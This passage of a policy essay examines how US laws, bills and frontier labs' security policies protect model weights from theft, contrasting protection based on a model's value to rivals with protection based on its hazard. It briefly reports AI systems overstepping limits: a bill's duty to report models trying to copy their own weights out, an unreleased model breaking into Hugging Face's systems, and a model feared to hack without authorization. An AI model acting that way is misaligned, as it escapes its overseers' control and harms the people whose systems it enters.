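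The legal basis was new. Mayer Brown points out that the bureau had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export. Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over remote access, and this suggests the bureau lacks that power now. The letter also relied on provisions about the military intelligence services of particular countries, such as China and Russia, to restrict foreigners everywhere. One of Anthropic's customers, an American company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the letter. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

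On June 26 Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again and exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's. On June 30, 18 days after the dispute began, he withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him citing a new evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models.

The episode made the framework look less voluntary. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order. An October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that private letters to single companies were replacing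 open rules for everyone. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases but wants the process set out in law.

For lab security, the letter matters mainly as a precedent. It shows that the government will act against a frontier lab within days when it thinks a model is dangerous. Under the letter, even an engineer who had helped build Mythos 5 would have needed a license to work on it if she was not American. Officials exempted such employees after two weeks, but a permanent nationality rule this strict would affect many of the foreign researchers American labs depend on.

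### Bills about theft, insiders and distillation

On the day Trump signed his order, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat from New York, introduced S. 4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). Much of the bill would limit how the military may use AI, for example by forbidding AI to select nuclear targets. Another part would require companies that supply frontier models to the Pentagon to report, within 72 hours, any theft of model weights, credible evidence of an attempted theft, efforts by foreign adversaries to place or recruit insiders, and cases in which a model tried to copy its own weights out.

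The bill's reporting duty is broader than Section 1513 because it covers models that a contractor develops or trains, not only those it sells to the Pentagon, so an attempt to steal an internal model would have to be reported. Companies would also have seven days to report previously undisclosed signs that a model could automate research toward more powerful AI, if this posed a significant risk to national security. That would give the government early notice of the development Aschenbrenner considered most dangerous to lose. The Senate referred the bill to its Armed Services Committee.

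In October, Gillibrand and Senator Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, proposed a narrower bill, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. It would require companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million to disclose their security practices and who has access to their model weights, and to confirm every 90 days that this information is still accurate. They would also have to report any theft of weights within 72 hours.

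The two sponsors gave different reasons for the bill. Banks told Vincent that it would "maintain America's critical AI advantage" by helping stop insider threats. Gillibrand spoke of powerful AI without guardrails and of possible catastrophe. Security is one of the few AI policies that people with either concern can support, which may explain why AI security bills often have sponsors from both parties.

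Neither bill would require companies to meet a particular security level. Their main effect would be to inform the government of thefts that a company might otherwise keep quiet. This would help officials judge how much China has already taken, which cannot be determined from the public record. The reports would go to the Pentagon, and Congress would be told of incidents under S. 4656, but the public might still not hear about them.

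A third proposal, the CATS Act, would give labs some protection from antitrust charges when they share information about threats. Antitrust law forbids competitors to act together in some ways, so companies that agree on common practices risk breaking it. Google supports the bill, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026). Sharing warnings is a small burden on a company, so the bill could help even if each lab still feared falling behind by slowing down for security.

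In October a bipartisan group introduced a bill directing the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidance on stopping distillation. One sponsor said that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" for American companies and that distillation rewards stealing over innovation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). This is purely value-based protection, since the complaint is about who pays for progress. In July, Treasury Secretary Bessent had threatened sanctions for the same practice. Sanctions could bind foreign companies and anyone who deals with them, but NIST's guidance would be voluntary. The April memo and the September advisory on distillation also require nothing of American labs.

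The defense bill for fiscal 2027 is the most likely way for some of these ideas to become law. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their versions by mid-October. In Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, Banks describes a provision that would make AI contractors report possible insider threats, and mentions his concern about Chinese nationals working in the labs. The Senate committee's summary of its version does not list such a provision under AI, but it does list security standards for the AI agents that the Pentagon uses and a plan for private data centers on military bases. Such data centers could be easier to guard than commercial ones, though the summary does not present them as protection for labs.

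### The state laws

Illinois has gone further than the federal government in requiring companies to protect model weights. From January 1, 2027, it will require large frontier developers to protect their weights against theft, tampering and unauthorized access, as Nee explains in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*. The duty applies whether or not a company sells to the military, so it covers Anthropic as well as OpenAI. Illinois will also be the first state to require yearly independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

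Illinois passed its law for safety rather than to preserve the US lead over China. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a similar aim. It requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights, but they must report a theft as a safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. If China stole a model and quietly used it to catch up, the company would not have to report the theft under that law.

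State laws also have a practical weakness. Illinois has no intelligence service to warn companies about Chinese operations or to test their defenses as a foreign government would. Illinois can make a lab take the precautions a careful company should take anyway, which may be enough to stop criminals but not China's best spies.

### How far policy has followed the rhetoric

The US lead over China appears most often as a reason in documents that require the least of labs. The Action Plan justifies lab security entirely by American leadership but proposes only collaboration. Documents that have bound or will soon bind companies mostly rely on other reasons. Lutnick cited foreign military intelligence, Illinois's goal was safety, and Section 1513 ties protection to the harm that theft or sabotage could do. No federal document requires a lab to reach SL4 or SL5, and no federal security rule yet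 covers models that a lab keeps internal and doesn't sell to the Pentagon.

One explanation is that officials accept the goal but think binding rules would defeat it. The Action Plan begins with removing "red tape", and Kessler told Congress that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". The break-even arithmetic gives this view some support in the case of the strictest measures, which could use up more of a short lead than they protect.

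But that is a poor reason to omit the cheap measures, which are worthwhile even if they make theft only slightly less likely. A government that believed its own statements about the lead would probably have required at least these measures by now. The US government may be doing more in private, such as giving labs classified warnings, but that help still depends on each company's willingness to act.

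Some officials surely use the US lead to justify policies they want for other reasons, such as quicker permits or fewer state laws. Section 1513 is the best evidence that others take theft seriously, because it covers research secrets as well as model weights and requires the strictest protection for the most capable systems. Its effect will depend on how soon the Pentagon writes the rules and how much delay it will accept.

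| Document | Reason given | What it protects | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Memorandum, October 2024 | Lead and harm | Weights, some data and code | Federal agencies |
| AI Diffusion rule, January 2025 | Lead and harm | Large closed models' weights sent or stored abroad | Exporters on paper, but the government does not enforce it |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Lead | AI companies' work in general | No company |
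| Defense act for fiscal 2026, Section 6601 | Theft and sabotage by hostile states | AI systems and their supply chain | The NSA, which must write guidance |
| Defense act for fiscal 2026, Section 1513 | Harm from theft or tampering | Weights, methods, code and data of AI the Pentagon acquires | Military contractors, once the Pentagon writes the rules |
| Executive order, June 2026 | Innovation and security | Nothing directly; it arranges tests before release | No company; voluntary |
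| Letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | Harm: use by foreign military intelligence | Access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Anthropic, from June 12 to June 30 |
| S. 4656, June 2026 | Secure and accountable military AI | Nothing directly; contractors would report thefts and attempts | Nobody yet |
| Insider threat bill, October 2026 | Lead (Banks) and harm (Gillibrand) | Nothing directly; large contractors would report on access and thefts | Nobody yet |
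| Distillation bill, October 2026 | Cost of staying ahead | Abilities that rivals copy from a model's answers | Nobody yet; NIST would write guidance |
| Defense bill for fiscal 2027 | Military strength in general | AI agents the Pentagon uses; possibly reports on insiders | Nobody as of mid-October 2026 |
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act, July 2026 | Harm | Weights | Large frontier developers, from January 2027 |

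## Which models to protect: value compared with hazard

Section 1513 and the Illinois law are both meant to prevent harm, so they focus on the most dangerous models. A government that mainly wanted to stay ahead of China would protect whatever China would gain most from stealing.

China's gain from stealing a model is the difference between what it could do with that model and what it can already do with the models it has. Suppose an American lab develops a programming model that needs half as many chips as competing models for the same work. Nobody could use that efficiency to make a weapon. But China is short of chips, and a stolen copy would let it do twice as much programming with the chips it sets aside for that work. Preserving the US lead is therefore a reason to protect this model strongly, even though its danger alone would justify only the ordinary precautions of a careful software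 company.

### Security that depends on danger

The labs' published policies mostly tie a model's security to how dangerous it is. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones.

Anthropic describes its original policy as a set of if-then commitments. If a model passed a *capability threshold*, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. It called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels and put the third, ASL-3, into effect in May 2025. Anthropic says it sometimes could not be sure whether a model had passed a threshold, so it added the safeguards as a precaution.

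The ASL-3 security standard was meant to keep the weights from most attackers, including criminals, terrorists and corporate spies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) also covered state hackers who attack many targets with standard methods, but it excluded state programs that specifically targeted the company. Anthropic excluded these programs because it expected tests to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase such a state's ability to do harm. In the same month, Anthropic narrowed the standard further, so that it no longer covered any employee working for a foreign state, or anyone who had or could request access to the systems that process the weights.

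Leaving state attackers out of the standard makes sense if the aim is to prevent harm. A government with its own weapons laboratories needs little help from a chatbot to make a pathogen, while a small terrorist group might need a lot. But if the aim is to preserve the US lead over China, the standard left out the most important attacker. Chinese intelligence could have stolen Anthropic's best model even if the company had fully met the standard.

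A hazard-based policy can also require protection against states if a model would make them more dangerous. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

### What the labs' policies say now

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have published thresholds for when a model needs stronger security, but none of these thresholds is based on how commercially or militarily valuable the model would be to a rival.

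Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and has revised the details since, most recently in May. Williams and Freund explain that the company still promises at least ASL-3 protection for models that pass its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do. It now lists RAND's SL4 only as a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic would go beyond its current promises if other companies did the same or if it had a clear lead over them. Under this policy, a lead would allow Anthropic to strengthen its security, whereas the hawks treat the lead as the reason to do so.

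The policy comes closest to addressing military value in its definition of a "highly capable" model. Such a model could automate or greatly speed up the work of large research teams in fields where rapid progress could "threaten international security or rapidly disrupt the global balance of power". If Anthropic heavily redacts a public risk report on such a model, outside reviewers must check the redactions. Meeting this definition does not trigger stronger protection for the model's weights.

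Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, gives a reason for each security level it recommends. For a model that could help people with modest resources cause mass harm with biological or similar weapons, Google recommends "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's SL2 plus measures such as background checks and staff who look for disloyal insiders. Google argues that the people such a model would help most are unlikely to be skilled enough to steal it.

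Google recommends the same security level for a model that would greatly help hackers. It accepts that states might want such a model but considers stricter security "likely not warranted", because defenders can use AI too and because the extra security would slow innovation. Anyone who wanted to preserve the US lead over China would probably think stricter security is warranted.

The strictest levels in Google's framework are for models that do AI research. Google recommends SL3 for a model that has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and SL4 for one that can do all the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at about the same cost. Google warns that a thief could use the model to build far more powerful ones. The framework does not mention China, but the hawks also want the strongest protection for an automated researcher.

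OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a model that reaches Critical, it must also have safeguards in place during development. Astra was the first model to reach Critical, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026. Given suitable tools, Astra can discover new weaknesses in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack through them, and it does not need step-by-step human direction.

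Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework by then, partly because another unreleased model had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI also published a separate framework in May 2026 to meet legal requirements. The risks it names are hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

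The labs protect some things simply because they are valuable. OpenAI (2025) described strict access controls and hiring people to test its defenses in order to protect "high value algorithmic secrets", without tying this to any danger threshold. In 2024 Anthropic planned to restrict access to its training techniques and to monitor who looked at "high value IP". Google notes that considerations outside its framework may lead it to protect a model more strictly. The published policies therefore understate how much the labs protect for commercial reasons, and outsiders can't tell from them whether that protection would stop an attack by a state.

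Delaying a model's release because it is dangerous can increase what a thief would gain by stealing it. According to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Anthropic said in November that it would hold back its newest model for at least six more weeks and limit its own employees' use of it. The company feared that, without better safeguards, criminals would misuse the model or the model would take unauthorized actions such as hacking. If China stole the model during the delay, China would have it weeks before any American customer could buy it.

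### Four models

The two approaches recommend different protection for three of the following four models.

| Model | What China would gain | What harm the model could do | Value-based protection | Hazard-based protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A highly efficient coding model with little capacity for harm | More work from scarce chips | Little | Strong, until China has an equal | Ordinary company security |
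| A small specialist biology model | Little, if China can train its own | Possibly mass casualties | Ordinary company security | Strong against criminals and terrorists |
| An internal model that speeds up AI research | Possibly more than the whole current lead | Severe, through the models it helps to build | The strongest available | Strong, once the model passes a threshold |
| An old model that China has matched | Almost nothing | Depends on the model | Ordinary company security | Unchanged, if the model is still dangerous and the public cannot get an equal |

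Harmless coding models may be rare. A model that writes excellent software can often find flaws in other people's software too, as Mythos does. A thief could also try to make a stolen model dangerous by training it further, so the lab would have to show that the model would stay harmless despite such training. Many of the best coding models would therefore qualify for protection under both approaches.

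For the biology model, the likely attacker matters more than the model's price. China has the scientists and the chips to train a small model of its own, so stealing one would save it little. A terrorist group might have no other way to get one. Protecting against such a group costs far less than protecting against a state, which is the reasoning behind Google's SL2+.

Both approaches would protect an automated AI researcher, but they might start at different times. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), Anthropic was heavily using an unreleased successor to Mythos 5, which it called Model 2, internally in August 2026. Its researchers used the model to write software and automate engineering work, which sped up development. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is much higher. A model reaches it when it could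 fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one.

Suppose an internal model speeds up a lab's progress by 30%. That speedup would be well below a threshold of 100%, but over a year it would give the lab 3.6 extra months of progress, more than half of a six-month lead. A government that wanted to preserve the lead would protect the model as soon as it began to have this effect.

The case for protecting an old model depends on who has matched it. Anyone can now download a Chinese model about as good as GPT-5, so neither approach gives much reason to specially protect GPT-5's weights. Aschenbrenner reached a similar conclusion about GPT-4 in 2024. But before relaxing security, a lab should check whether the old weights would reveal research secrets it still uses.

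### When protection starts and ends

If the aim is to deny a rival an advantage, protection has to start before there is a model to test. A lab may have a valuable research idea for months before any model trained with it passes a danger threshold. Training data also needs early protection. A collection of expert-written examples that cost $100 million would save a rival roughly that much, even if every example were about tax law. Hazard-based policies mainly protect weights. Under them, a lab has reason to protect an idea only if it would make dangerous abilities easier to acquire.

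Protection based on a model's value also ends sooner than protection based on its hazard. If a Chinese lab privately develops a biology model as good as the best American one, China no longer has anything to gain from stealing the American model. A terrorist still cannot get either model, though, so a leak would be as dangerous as before. If the Chinese lab then releases its model publicly, protecting the American one does little to prevent harm. Google allows for this by saying it may lower its recommended security if equally capable public models have weaker protection.

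Some dangers also shrink over time. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI gives defenders of computer systems an advantage, letting them find and fix weaknesses before the ability to exploit them becomes widely available. If the most important repairs took six months, keeping a hacking model secret for that long would prevent much of the harm. Six months is also about how long a theft from an American lab would benefit a Chinese lab that only imitated. Under either approach, hacking models might therefore need protection for a similar length of time. A model that could help someone make a pathogen with no vaccine might need protection for decades.

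### Choosing a practical trigger

A government that wanted to protect models according to their value would need a rule for deciding which ones to cover. It could base the rule on the computing power used to train a model, the model's lead over the best Chinese one, or its military usefulness.

Computing power is the easiest criterion to measure. Before a training run starts, a lab knows roughly how much computing power it will need, so it can have its defenses ready. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure Biden's export rule also used. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its document for meeting legal requirements, uses thresholds of this kind, but the company's Preparedness Framework is based on what a model can do.

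But computing power is a poor measure of either value or danger. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens it trains on. A specialist biology model with 10 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, would take 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of 10^26. At the rate of improvement RAND gives, results that take 10^26 operations this year will take about 3.6 × 10^25 next year. A fixed threshold would then miss an efficient new model while still covering an older one that performs no better. The threshold also doesn't measure the value of a research secret.

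A model's lead over the best Chinese one is closer to what the hawks care about. In *The Race to What*, Bauschard (2026) asks which abilities such a lead covers, how large it is and how long it lasts, and any legal rule would have to settle these points. Suppose a rule protected American models for as long as China was at least four months behind. When DeepSeek V4 Pro came out, that protection would have continued under CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap but ended under DeepSeek's own estimate of two months. Both estimates describe how far behind China is now, and nobody can know how long a new American model will stay ahead until a Chinese model matches it.

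A simpler rule would be to protect a model until a Chinese one matched it on a fixed set of private tests. Officials could test hacking, AI research and other abilities separately, since China may catch up in one before another. CAISI already runs comparisons of this kind. The rule might protect some models for too long, because Chinese labs could have better models that nobody outside can test. Protecting a model for too long would waste some money and slow work somewhat, but it would not leak anything to China.

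Military usefulness is harder to define. A general-purpose model that translates documents and plans deliveries is useful to any army, so a loose definition would cover almost every model. Section 1513 covers only what the Pentagon buys, which leaves out the internal models that matter most. A better test is whether a model would let China's armed forces do something they cannot do with the models they already have. Only officials with access to classified information could judge this well. The NSA could help through its role in testing frontier models, although companies take part voluntarily.

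A workable rule could combine these measures. The government could test general-purpose models above a low computing threshold and protect those that no Chinese model equals in hacking, AI research or military work. Research secrets would need a separate rule based on how much computing they would save a rival. Dangerous specialist models would still need protection based on hazard, since many would fall below the threshold.

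### Whether every product would qualify

Almost every successful product gives its maker some advantage. If a model's value to a rival is enough to justify special protection, critics can fairly ask why the government shouldn't also guard every new drug and jet engine.

Broad restrictions could also weaken the lead they were meant to preserve. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made this argument about the AI Diffusion rule, telling the Bureau of Industry and Security that American companies need customers around the world for revenue and usage data, and that limits on the spread of models reduce both. The argument applies less to securing weights, because a company can protect them and still sell access to the model. It applies more to efforts to stop distillation, because those could lead companies to turn away or inconvenience legitimate customers.

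The best reply to the objection that everything would qualify is to limit special protection to models whose theft would harm the country much more than the company. This would exclude most commercial products. A hacking model that China's intelligence services might steal would qualify, but the efficient coding model might not, although the hawks could argue that even the coding model would strengthen China's whole economy.

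The same distinction helps answer the complaint that taxpayers would pay to guard private trade secrets. Suppose a theft would cost a lab $2 billion and the rest of the country $8 billion, and that a security measure costs $1 billion and makes the theft 20 percentage points less likely. The measure is worth $400 million to the lab (20% of $2 billion), so the lab will not buy it. But it is worth $2 billion to the country as a whole (20% of $10 billion), so the government has good reason to require it or to pay the remaining $600 million. If the rest of the country stood to lose only $1 billion, the measure would be worth $600 million in total and nobody should buy it.

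Requiring the measure would make the lab's owners and customers pay for it, which seems fairer when the lab can afford it. Public money makes more sense for things a company cannot buy, such as secret intelligence about foreign hackers. The Cipher Brief points out that the government already helps military contractors protect themselves, and that the Department of Energy runs a program for sharing cyber threat information with the power industry. It proposes something similar for AI companies. Such a program would cost far less than government-owned data centers.

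### What the public would still need to know

If a company is allowed to keep its research secret to preserve the national lead, it can also use that reason to hide evidence that a model is dangerous. Anthropic already lists protecting intellectual property as one reason it may remove passages from its public risk reports.

Toner told the senators that concerns about trade secrets must not become an excuse for withholding information about risks. She listed what the public and the government most need to know:

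- what tests show about a model's abilities and risks
- what goals the company trains the model to pursue
- why the company thinks its precautions are sufficient
- how far the company uses AI to automate its own research
- what employees report about dangers to the public

Facts about a model's abilities and risks overlap little with the secrets a rival would want most, such as its architecture, training recipe and full training data. A company can tell people that a model can break into well-protected systems without telling them how to build it. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) discusses the risks of the unreleased Model 2 and has a section on how the company protects its weights.

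Some information is useful to both the public and spies. If a lab published figures on how much AI is speeding up its research, people would have warning that an intelligence explosion might be starting, but the figures would also help a foreign intelligence service decide which lab to steal from and when. Toner suggests that companies publish what is safe to publish, send results that bear on national security to the government, and let independent auditors examine other sensitive material on company premises. She adds that spies can already try to steal this information from the companies, so storing a copy in a secure government system may add little risk.

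Anthropic has begun to use outside auditors and, Johnson reports, has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. Each additional person with access is someone a foreign intelligence service could recruit, so auditors would need the same vetting as employees.

If a lab tells each researcher only what their own work requires, as Aschenbrenner proposes, fewer people will know enough to notice that a model is dangerous. Those who do notice may be afraid to speak, because existing whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct and building a dangerous model may be legal. Toner wants Congress to pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would make it much easier for employees to share their concerns. The public will depend more on protections like these as labs become more secretive.
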